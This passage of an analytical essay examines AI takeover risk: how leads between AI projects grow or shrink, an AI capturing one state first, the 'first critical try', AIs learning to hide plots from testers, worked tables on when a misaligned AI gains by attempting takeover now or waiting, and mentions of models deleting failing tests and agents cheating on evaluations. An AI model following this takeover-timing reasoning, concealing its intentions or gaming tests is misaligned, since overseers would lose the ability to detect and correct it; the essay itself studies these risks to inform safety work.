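He explained this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind pushed both cars equally and provided 90 percent of the first car's acceleration. The distance between them then grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks a lot.

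Suppose the leader is a year ahead and the pace of research doubles every year. The follower can use everything that others publish but discovers nothing itself. The table shows how long the follower would take to match the leader's current knowledge, depending on what share of the leader's new ideas are its own secret discoveries. The second column applies Kokotajlo's rule that a lead of 30 years at the original pace is enough for a takeover.

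| Pace of research | Lead needed | Actual lead if 10% of new ideas are secret | If 30% are secret | If 50% are secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 years | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 3 years | 3 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |

In the 10 percent case, the leader has 12 times as many secrets by the time research is 100 times as fast, but the follower could find that many ideas in two months. A one-year lead lasts only if the leader finds as many new ideas as the rest of the world publishes. That condition is close to the one Kokotajlo's first argument was supposed to avoid.

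He concluded that the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for any one project to gain a decisive advantage. He thought his central argument now pointed towards nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. He still believed that a short lead would be enough when progress was fast, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were fairly common, but he no longer claimed that a project could easily keep such a lead.

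The retraction may go slightly too far, because the lead needed shrinks as well. In the table, a leader that makes 30 percent of its own new ideas falls far short of the necessary lead at 10 times the original pace, but has more than enough at 100 times, where the break-even share is about 18 percent. One reader suggested that the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo replied that this might be a better model. He also guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

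### How far ahead the leaders are

Leads in AI are now usually measured in months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared models that anyone can download with those that companies keep on their own servers. The gap had averaged four months since January, more than the three months they found in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private results may be more reliable, because developers can train a model to do well on public questions.

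Hacking matters more to a takeover than most of the skills in these averages. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models had been six to ten months behind the frontier through most of 2025. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

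These figures do not show a steady trend. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out what it did and catch up. AISI warned that its results could not predict how soon open models would match the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

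The gap between companies' best models can change just as quickly. In May, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Strong results on general benchmarks do not prove that the model was equally good at hacking.

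Release dates also understate the lead. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public could use a similar model, and Anthropic must have had it for some time before that. Some observers assume that companies' internal models are about six months ahead of their public ones, though they admit this is a guess. If they are right, the best internal model might be about a year ahead of the best open one in hacking. But rival companies have internal models too, so the leader's advantage over them is probably much smaller.

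Followers need fewer resources to catch up than leaders need to advance. They can train their models on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or learn from what a leader reveals about its methods. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of the gains from longer reasoning. This alone made similar systems much easier to build, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Rivals can also steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security whose highest level would withstand the best-resourced states, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

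### Concentration of computing power

The strongest reason to expect longer leads is that a few companies are acquiring much more computing power than their rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even so, the open models from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, are so far only six to seven months behind in hacking.

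Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half. If a developer's share of new ideas matched its share of computing power, OpenAI would fall short of the 18 percent in the earlier example. The comparison is crude, since companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and research also depends on people.

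That could change quickly. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. In November, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It also reported that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as the two companies combined, which limits how much they can spend to keep up. But the two companies could still check each other unless they merged or one fell far behind.

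An attacker may not need to be ahead of other AIs if the people it attacks are slow. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, doing so for six releases at about $1,000 each. Mozilla's own AI may well have been better than GLM-5.3, but that did not protect users who were still waiting for the updates.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

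A country could also gain a decisive advantage by becoming much richer than everyone else. In the Forethought article, Tom Davidson argues that once AI and robots can do most work, economic growth may keep getting faster, because a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. If bigger economies also grow faster, a small lead becomes enormous. He uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

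where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose one economy starts at 2 and another at 1. By the time the first has grown to 18, the second has reached only 1.8, so the lead has grown from twofold to tenfold. The formula eventually gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe only part of the process.

Trade among the other countries makes it harder for a leader to outgrow them, because their combined economy grows as one and the leader then needs more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

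Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. An American AI might show a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. The American government could ban such deals, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks a group of allies or a small group that had staged a coup might make that effort.

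A leader could also claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

Davidson thinks a single company would have a harder time, but that its success is surprisingly plausible. Suppose a company had a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and had bought $1 trillion of robots and factories. It would then need to exceed the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion of productive equipment. If its equipment doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson thinks machines probably wouldn't double that fast immediately after human-level AI, and estimates that each doubling would take about a year instead. He later thought the company's odds were better, because its AI might improve greatly before it had to start building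 at that speed.

A country much richer than the rest of the world might still be unable to dominate states with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this argument in an exchange with Davidson that appears in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dominate either country because both can threaten a nuclear attack. Davidson replied that such a rich country would probably also develop technology that could destroy its enemies' nuclear weapons before they could retaliate. Until it did, its economic lead would not be decisive against a nuclear state.

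### Sabotage

Rivals that could not catch up might attack the leader instead. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a system of deterrence called mutually assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival about to build superintelligence could secretly sabotage the project, launch an open cyberattack or bomb its data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to get a decisive lead. The threat would limit any one project's lead, even one that could do research much faster than everyone else.

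Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would stop progress permanently. An attack on a data centre would not stop people from designing better chips and more efficient training methods. Eventually, developers might be able to surpass today's best models without a large data centre, which would leave no obvious target. They think deterrence could still buy time, and they prefer it to a race. A state that believed a rival was about to win could also have a reason to start a war.

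The leader can use sabotage too. One of Davidson's critics imagined that the first company or country with superintelligence expects a rival to catch up in six months. It could spend the first three months developing weapons or political schemes to slow the rival down. Followers would then have to defend themselves against an AI better than their own, and a lead of a few months might last much longer. Davidson agreed that the leader would gain a massive advantage if it could stop others from building superintelligence for years.

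These arguments treat the leader as a group of people, but the leader's AI might have goals of its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast AI progress might produce a large lead and also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, so no state would end up with the advantage. This gives states a reason not to race, but it does not protect against an AI takeover, since the AI could keep the lead for itself. Sabotage would work poorly against an AI that hid its abilities, because rivals would not know how far ahead it was. Stealing a misaligned AI would narrow the gap between countries, but the thieves would then be running another copy of it.

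### One state before the world

An AI might take over one country before it tries to take over the world. Kokotajlo made a similar point when he retracted his argument. Christiano had agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo thought that a company, once its own AIs had taken control of it, might gain control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some dishonest methods rather than by fighting it. Small groups have often gained control of large institutions without being stronger than them.

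One of Davidson's critics described how this might begin. A company could persuade the government to combine the country's AI chips in one national project, supposedly to go faster and beat China. The plan's details would put the company's leaders in charge and give its models most of the chips. The company would thus take its domestic rivals' computing power without attacking them.

otto.barten, who has also suggested that a state takeover might come before a world takeover, expects governments to notice such a danger and take control of the project first. His examples are Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb but did not use it to seize power, and Anthropic, which used Mythos to help repair other people's software. He expects that a military agency with a similar advantage would hand it to the government. This is reassuring about most organisations' intentions, but it does not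 help if the AI itself is misaligned and the government takes control of it without realising. He also worries that people outside the United States, more than 95 percent of humanity, would have no say in what an American government did with such power.

An AI that took over a powerful state would need a much smaller lead over everyone else. If it controlled the United States, it would have about a quarter of the world's output and a nuclear-armed military, and other countries would have lost their strongest potential ally. It could also give orders to the five American companies that Epoch AI estimates owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That would be far more than any single developer uses today.

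It is less clear how much people could learn from a coup by humans who used AI. Some people think the danger of an AI takeover would then be much lower, because the AIs would have been able to seize a country but handed power to the people giving the orders. Others answer that competition with other countries would continue, probably recklessly. Misaligned AIs might also have obeyed because they still needed people, and could keep working through people until the AIs had enough power to do without them.

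## Whether experience with weaker AIs is enough

An AI that obeys because it still needs people can look exactly like one that obeys because it is loyal. Developers can safely test AIs only while the AIs are too weak to take over, so once an AI is strong enough, they have to rely on what they learned from weaker ones. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call the first time this happens the first critical try. *The Problem* argues that many of the difficulties with superintelligence will not appear in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on this try without practice.

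Many critics answer that gradual progress would give people practice. Clara Collier wrote in her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk* that if AI improves continuously, humanity will have more than one shot. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply named after the book's initials, compares the situation to an asteroid on course for the Earth. Engineers already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but they might still have only one chance to deflect it, and a miss would kill everyone. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (FOOM is slang for an explosive rise in machine intelligence), Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something from earlier experiments and failures.

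Even with a moving threshold, there will be a first critical try if any AI ever becomes able to take over, whether progress towards that point takes a week or thirty years. A rising threshold could postpone it, perhaps forever if defences always improved faster than the strongest AI. A falling threshold could bring it forward without anyone noticing. For example, a model might pass all its safety tests in 2030 and become able to take over by 2033 because armies and power stations had come to run on it. Its developers would have released nothing new, so they would have no obvious reason to test it again.

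### The dragon argument

In the 2025 debate about *The Problem*, Shlegeris cited the passage on the first critical try as a claim that holds only if superintelligence arrives suddenly. Yudkowsky disagreed, and asked him to imagine a city raising a dragon. The citizens can safely study the dragon while it is a baby, but one day it will be strong enough to defeat their army and burn the city, and what they learned from the baby must then be true of the adult. Yudkowsky argued that it doesn't matter whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up. He also argued that it wouldn't help to have a hundred dragons that mature at slightly different rates, each with an owner who believes it is loyal, because at some point the dragons would still become strong enough to kill everyone, and the citizens would have only what they learned before then to go on.

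Another participant explained why this is harder than most engineering. Carmakers can crash-test cars practically identical to the ones they sell. Satellite builders cannot reproduce every condition of space on the ground, and some satellites fail. A capable AI adds a further problem, because it would notice whether it had a real opportunity to take over. It would be like a satellite that ran one program on the ground and a different one in orbit, and its builders could test only the first.

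Shlegeris accepted that nobody can remove all the risk. But Yudkowsky was claiming that lessons from weaker AIs would probably fail with more capable ones, and Shlegeris didn't think that pointing out differences between the two situations was enough to show this. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though the two places differ. Yudkowsky would also have to say which differences matter and why.

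Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical example in which 24 things change between the AIs that cannot kill everyone and the AIs that can. Observant researchers notice 12 of the changes early because weaker AIs show signs of them. They think of 6 more and produce them in the laboratory. Nobody foresees the last 6. If those 6 changes make a third of the researchers' solutions fail, everyone dies. When someone asked what changes he meant, his examples included AIs becoming smarter than any person and then smarter than humanity, being designed by the previous generation of AIs, and gaining access to things that were out of reach during their training.

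A critic objected that a two-thirds success rate should be plenty, because if several monitors watch an AI for bad intentions, developers can switch it off as soon as one raises the alarm. The disagreement is about whether safety requires every solution to work or only one. If there are six solutions, each with an independent two-thirds chance of still working, the chance of safety is about 9 percent if all of them are needed and 99.9 percent if any one is enough. The critic's arrangement is better, but it loses most of its advantage if the monitors share blind spots, as similar models often do.

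Another participant asked why so much should change at once if progress is gradual. If the changes came one at a time, researchers could deal with each before the next. The participant could think of one exception, which was that each AI's decision about joining a coup might depend on what it expected the others to do, so many AIs might change their minds together.

Yudkowsky said that current methods were already failing, because Anthropic's Sonnet model sometimes deleted tests that its code could not pass instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris thought this was a poor example of a surprise, because many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted such cheating for years, and developers seemed to have reduced it even as models improved. He said that if each tenfold increase in effective computing power brought strange new behaviour that researchers could not find in weaker models, even when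 they went back to look, he would start to expect more at every step. He did not think they had seen much of that.

Yudkowsky answered that what matters is what researchers actually miss, not what they could have found. This is a fair point about the real world, and Shlegeris largely conceded it, saying that AI companies would probably be far more reckless than the careful researchers he had in mind. He was arguing only that the dragon story does not prove that careful research must fail. Yudkowsky conceded in turn that if a few more years of testing were enough, the world might be able to gain that time through measures less drastic than a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, though he did not believe a few years would be enough.

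### When AIs begin to plot

Shlegeris's other reply was that Yudkowsky had treated two changes as one. As AIs become more capable, they may begin to plot against people, and they may become able to win. These changes need not happen at similar levels of capability. Individual humans, for example, are clever enough to plot against one another but cannot overpower humanity.

If AIs begin to scheme only long after they have surpassed people at everything, people will have very capable and honest AIs to help them prepare. Greenblatt thought there was about a 60 percent chance that AIs would not generally scheme until some time after they had surpassed the best human experts at nearly everything. If AIs begin to scheme long before they could win, researchers can catch them and test remedies. Shlegeris compared this to breeding dragons that start scheming while they are still small. He admitted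 that neither argument was very robust, but he thought the leap Yudkowsky feared would be much less dangerous if developers could be confident, when they made it, that their AIs were not working against them.

Greenblatt pointed out that AIs might also learn to hide their plots well before they could take over. To put numbers on his argument, suppose AIs begin to plot at a capability of 40, can reliably hide their plots at 50 and can take over at 80. Researchers can then study plotters only between 40 and 50, and have to assume that the results still hold up to 80. The plotters they catch are the ones that are bad at hiding, and these may differ from the others in important ways. If the plots seem to stop near 50, researchers will not know whether they have stopped the AIs from plotting or taught them to hide it better.

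All of these levels except the first depend heavily on the world around the AI. If hardening raised the takeover threshold from 80 to 100, people would have more time, but AIs above 50 could still hide, so researchers would gain no additional plotters to study. Better detection would help researchers more. If it raised the level at which AIs can hide from 50 to 70, researchers could study plotters from 40 to 70 and would have to extrapolate only from there to 80. If automation meanwhile lowered the takeover threshold to 70, AIs would be able to take over as soon as they could hide.

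Barak, who also works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks it unlikely that AIs would hide their intentions so well for so long. Yudkowsky and Soares compared testing an AI to making a colleague called Bob the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. Bob behaves because he knows the townspeople can still beat him up. Barak answered that in reality there would be many generations of Bobs, starting as interns and rising to run real towns and provinces. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks an early model would do this only if it cared about nothing but taking over and identified so closely with later models that it was content to let them do it.

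Barak accepts that people may fail, but he expects this to happen only after many attempts, with each failure doing more harm than the one before. Yudkowsky expects people to get one attempt, after a period in which nothing looks very wrong. Which of them is right depends a good deal on whether a misaligned AI has reason to act before it is likely to win.

### Acting early or waiting

Suppose a misaligned AI values control of the world at 100, being left running without ever attempting takeover at 5, and being deleted, retrained or replaced at 0. Its developers will delete it if it tries to take over and fails, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that they will retrain or replace it. Its chance of a successful takeover today is 10 percent, so trying now is worth 10. The value of waiting depends on how the capability needed for takeover changes relative to the AI's capability.

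| Threshold compared with the AI's strength | Chance of success in a year | Value of trying now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 40% | 10 | 32 |
| Stays level | 10% | 10 | 8 |
| Rises | 2% | 10 | 4 |

If the threshold falls, the AI should wait, because an 80 percent chance of surviving to make an attempt worth 40 is worth 32. If the threshold rises, the AI should try now, even with only a 10 percent chance of success. An attempt in a year would be worth only 2, so the AI would settle for being left alone, and an 80 percent chance of that is worth 4. If the threshold stays level, the AI should still act now because it might be replaced if it waits. It should wait only if its chance of success in a year, if it survives, will be above 12.5 percent.

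An AI with only a 2 percent chance of success today should not attempt a takeover, because an attempt is worth less to it than being left alone. Early attempts are therefore most likely from AIs that have a chance worth taking and are about to lose it. Defences that were strong from the start would give such an AI no reason to act, but defences that arrive late and quickly might provoke an attempt.

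The result also depends on how long a model expects to last. Companies often replace models within a year or two. If the chance of replacement within the year were 90 percent, waiting would be worth only 4 even with a falling threshold, and the AI would do better to act immediately. But an AI that valued a takeover by its successor as much as its own would lose nothing by being replaced. Greenblatt raised this possibility with Barak because AIs allied in this way could be very patient. There is evidence that some models treat their own family a little better than others, but it falls far short of showing that they would give up their only chance at takeover for a successor.

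These calculations assume that the AI knows its odds and cares only about the result. An AI that overestimated its chances or had scruples about some methods might act at a different time.

### Preventive war

Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) traces some wars to promises that states cannot make credibly. For example, a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep to today's bargain once it is stronger, so its declining rival may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that the rival may do this even if it does not fear a later attack, because it expects to have to accept a worse peace.

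In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised not to use its new strength to push harder in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but that the First World War also had other causes.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for when this happens. Let d be the share of the disputed resources that a war would destroy, and Δ the amount by which the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall. If both sides are patient enough, the declining side will attack when

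Δ × (1 − d) > d

If a war destroys 20 percent of everything, the chance has to fall by more than 25 percentage points, and if it destroys 10 percent, by just over 11 points. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough.

Suppose an AI has a 40 percent chance of beating humanity, new defences will soon cut this to 10 percent, and a war would destroy 20 percent of what the two sides are fighting over. If the AI fights now, it can expect 40 percent of the remaining 80, or 32. If it waits, people will have a 90 percent chance of winning and will accept no less than 72, so the AI can keep at most 28. The AI therefore fights now, even though the 28 assumes it would get everything saved by avoiding a war. If people dictated the terms, they would need to leave it only 8.

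*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies this theory to AIs with roughly human abilities. Goldstein treats the AIs as the rising side because more computing power and data improve them, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. Humans would then have a motive to attack preventively, and the AIs, expecting this, might strike first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous, since Fearon's later work argued that rational rivals can bargain their way through gradual shifts in power. He therefore suggests capping how much AI capabilities can increase.

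A single model can become weaker relative to the rest of the world even while AIs in general become stronger. Its abilities may be fixed when its training ends, while defenders get new tools every few months. The progress of other AIs, including its own successors, then gives it a motive to attack early. If it regards those AIs as allies, their progress strengthens its side, and it has reason to wait.

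Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think law could change these incentives. They consider moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but could also lose a conflict. Under current law an AI is property, and its owner may change or delete it at will. The AI therefore has nothing to lose by resisting, and its owner has a strong reason to shut it down if it has the wrong goals. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides profit from many small exchanges that neither wants to end.

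In the earlier example, such rights would increase the value of being left alone. If they raised it from 5 to 15, waiting would be worth 12, and the AI would no longer gamble on a 10 percent chance even though the threshold was rising. But an AI with a 40 percent chance would still try, so the rights would have to become more valuable as the AI's odds improved.

Owning property such as data centres might make an AI more content with peace, but it would also make the AI stronger, and so might make it better able to break the peace. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin wanted some small islands from Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the result was a war that both sides would rather have avoided.

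The theory of preventive war fits a hidden AI less well than it fits a state. In Fearon's account, both sides know each other's strength and motives. People might not know that a scheming AI existed, so they could not bargain with it. Goldstein also expects many people to be so sure they can control AIs that they see no need to bargain. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting when an AI would act than for designing a deal to stop it.

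### Failed attempts as warnings

If misaligned AIs sometimes attempt takeover at poor odds, people may see several failed attempts before one succeeds. But attempts that have a substantial chance of success are dangerous. If five AIs in turn each had a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would be 5 percent. The safest warnings therefore come from the AIs least able to take over, which are also the least like the AIs people need to learn about. *Contra Collier on IABIED* accepts that a weaker AI's failed attempt might provide useful information, but denies that it would give people experience with AIs strong enough to succeed.

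Kokotajlo told Barak in 2025 that he did not expect to see an AI scheme against its own company, seize its data centre or win its leaders' trust, cause further trouble, and then get caught. If he had expected this to happen repeatedly, he would have thought people had several chances to learn how to control such AIs. The attack on Hugging Face in July resembled part of this scenario, although the agents were only trying to cheat on their tests. It supports Barak's view that visible failures will come well before a takeover, but it offers little evidence about an AI that has a reason to stay hidden.

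The AIs that fail early are also a biased sample. Suppose a company has ten misaligned models, of which four are impatient and six will wait until they are likely to win. The company catches the four and trains its later models not to do what they did. Attempts stop and the company's models appear safe, but the six are still waiting. One researcher in the discussion with Barak expected something like this by default. As models get better at recognising tests and receive more safety training, observed misbehaviour would fall to zero, which would look like progress. Companies would also have commercial reasons to remove the behaviour that customers notice without finding its cause.

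Another participant said that companies' plans for stronger AIs would at least be more plausible if the companies nearly eliminated today's failures, such as models deleting whole codebases or lying in their written reasoning. This is a reasonable minimum, since a company that cannot stop the failures it sees is unlikely to stop the ones it doesn't see. Because of the waiting models, though, a low failure rate is much weaker evidence of safety than a high rate is of danger.

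People can also misread a warning. One commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* compared AI safety to car safety, which engineers improve step by step without ever finishing. Another replied with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but those shuttles had come home safely, and NASA kept launching. A run of failed takeover attempts could reassure people in the same way, because the defences would have held each time.

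Developers could try to provoke a takeover attempt while it was still likely to fail. Suppose an AI's chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act when it believes the chance has reached 23 percent. If researchers can make it believe its chance is five points higher than it is, it will act on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent. The participant who suggested this example pointed out that an 18 percent risk of losing the world is still enormous, and that nobody knows what the researchers should do next to make sure the AI would behave on day 23. Deceiving a weaker AI would be much safer, and researchers could do it many times with simulated opportunities. But the better AIs become at telling a simulation from the real thing, the less researchers will learn from these tests.

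A failed attempt would be useful even if it taught researchers nothing about the AI's goals. It would show defenders which accounts, machines or people the AI had tried to use, and they could close that route to every other AI. Any AI that had been counting on the same route would then need more capability to succeed. An AI with a different plan would lose nothing and would have learned how the defenders respond.

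## Estimating takeover risk over time

Every route that defenders close raises the takeover threshold, but AIs also keep improving. Whether and when an AI could take over therefore depends on how fast the threshold and AI capability each grow. Suppose, for illustration only, that the strongest misaligned AI has one-sixteenth of the capability it would need today, and that its capability doubles every six months. If the threshold stays fixed, the AI reaches it after four doublings, which take two years. If the threshold doubles every year, the gap shrinks by only one doubling a year, so the AI needs four years. If the threshold also doubles every six months, the AI never reaches it.

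In general, the number of years until the AI reaches the threshold is

T = n / (a − w)

where n is the number of doublings by which the AI falls short today, and a and w are the number of times that the AI's capability and the threshold double each year. The next table also shows what happens if the first guess, one-sixteenth, is wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

| Threshold | AI starts at 1/4 | AI starts at 1/16 | AI starts at 1/64 |
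|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 8 months | 1 year 4 months | 2 years |
| Stays fixed | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Doubles every year | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Doubles every eight months | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Doubles every six months | never | never | never |

If AI capability doubles every six months and the threshold for takeover is fixed, a fourfold error in estimating today's capability shifts the projected date of reaching the threshold by one year. If the threshold doubles every eight months, the same error shifts the date by four years. Errors in the growth rates matter even more. If AI is now at one-sixteenth of the threshold, it gets there in eight years when the threshold doubles every eight months, but never when the threshold doubles every six.

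Neither rate is likely to stay constant. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that AI's total capacity for cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Defenders can use AI too, but he expects human decisions and institutions to speed up much less than technology. For example, American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' notice.

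Evidence also suggests that AI progress is already getting faster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports on a METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the gain to AI doing AI research. If the AI in the example began to double every three months while the threshold still doubled every year, the wait would shrink from four years to 16 months. If the threshold also began to double twice as fast, every six months, the wait would still shrink to two years, so even equal acceleration on both sides brings the date closer.

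### What a single scale hides

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki make a similar comparison in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which they published in October. They define a "capability-control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the capabilities of an AI that matter in a particular deployment. C_control stands for the combined ability of developers, institutions and governments to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt that AI. The formula is meant only as shorthand, because nobody has a common scale for the two. Rescaling two unrelated scores to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. "One-sixteenth of the threshold" has the same problem, since it sounds like a measurement but has no unit.

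The Sienickis prefer a separate requirement for each way control can fail, because an average can hide a weak defence. Suppose an AI could take over either by hacking or with an engineered disease, and starts with one-sixteenth of the capability each route needs. Its capability doubles every six months. Software defences improve just as fast, but the capability needed for the disease route doubles only every two years. The AI never succeeds by hacking, but it can use the disease after two years and eight months. Averaging the two rates of improvement would give five years and four months. If the AI needed both abilities at once, the average would instead give too early a date, because takeover would depend on the ability that took longer to reach.

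Judging safety requires knowing whether an AI is strong enough to escape its overseers, as well as how the gap between them is changing. An AI may gain on its overseers for years and still be far too weak to escape, while one that is already strong enough remains so even if the gap stops growing.

Even when a scale has a clear unit, someone has to decide where the threshold lies. When TakeOverBench, the website described earlier, opened in January, its chart set 100 percent at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Kwa commented that METR did not think eight hours was enough for a takeover, and within a week the site had moved the mark to 40. The length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months, so the change equaled about 16 months of progress. One of the site's creators wrote in the comments on *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that none of them knows exactly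 where the threshold is.

### Adding up the years

An AI may not take over when it reaches the threshold, because it may be loyal, try and fail, or wait. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who helped create the AI 2027 scenario, explains that its misaligned AIs are "not in a rush". They become superintelligent in about a year, then spend two years building robots and factories, and kill people only when they are almost certain they can survive without them.

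Forecasters can instead estimate the chance of a takeover in each year, assuming that none has happened yet. If these yearly risks are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance that a takeover has happened by the end of year N is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_N)

Suppose the risk climbs for four years as AIs overtake the defences, and then falls as the defences catch up.

| Year | Risk in that year | Chance of a takeover so far |
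|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 6% | 24% |
| 6 | 3% | 26% |
| 7 | 1% | 27% |

The total risk keeps rising even as the yearly risk falls, and the risk after year 7 matters as much as the peak. If the yearly risk keeps halving, the total never goes much above 27 percent. If the yearly risk stays at 1 percent, the total reaches 56 percent after another 50 years, so a small lasting risk can add more to the total than a high peak that lasts a few years.

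The formula allows the risk to change from year to year, but forecasters often use the same number every year, which ignores what people learn. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AIs are loyal and pose no risk, and a 50 percent chance that they are misaligned and have a 20 percent chance of taking over each year. The risk in the first year is 10 percent. If five years pass without a takeover, the chance that the AIs are misaligned falls to about 25 percent, and the risk for the next year falls to about 5 percent. The AIs and the defences have not changed, but the lack of a takeover is evidence that the AIs are loyal. Using 10 percent every year would give a total risk of 41 percent over the five years, while the correct figure is 34 percent.

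Years without a takeover attempt are reassuring only if misaligned AIs act at a steady rate. If they all wait until year 6, an initial 50 percent chance that the AIs are misaligned is still 50 percent after five such years, and the risk in year 6 could be higher than in all the earlier years combined.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that civilisations must pass through once they can destroy themselves. Philosophers now use the phrase for the hypothesis that the risk of an existential catastrophe is high today but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and an AI takeover could be one.

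The philosopher David Thorstad, who has criticised the hypothesis, points out that people who think the risk is high need it most. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in every century, forever. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the risk is instead 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in each later one, removing this century's risk raises the average from 800 centuries to 1,000. Anyone who says both that the danger is great and that preventing it would protect a vast future is therefore assuming that the risk will fall.

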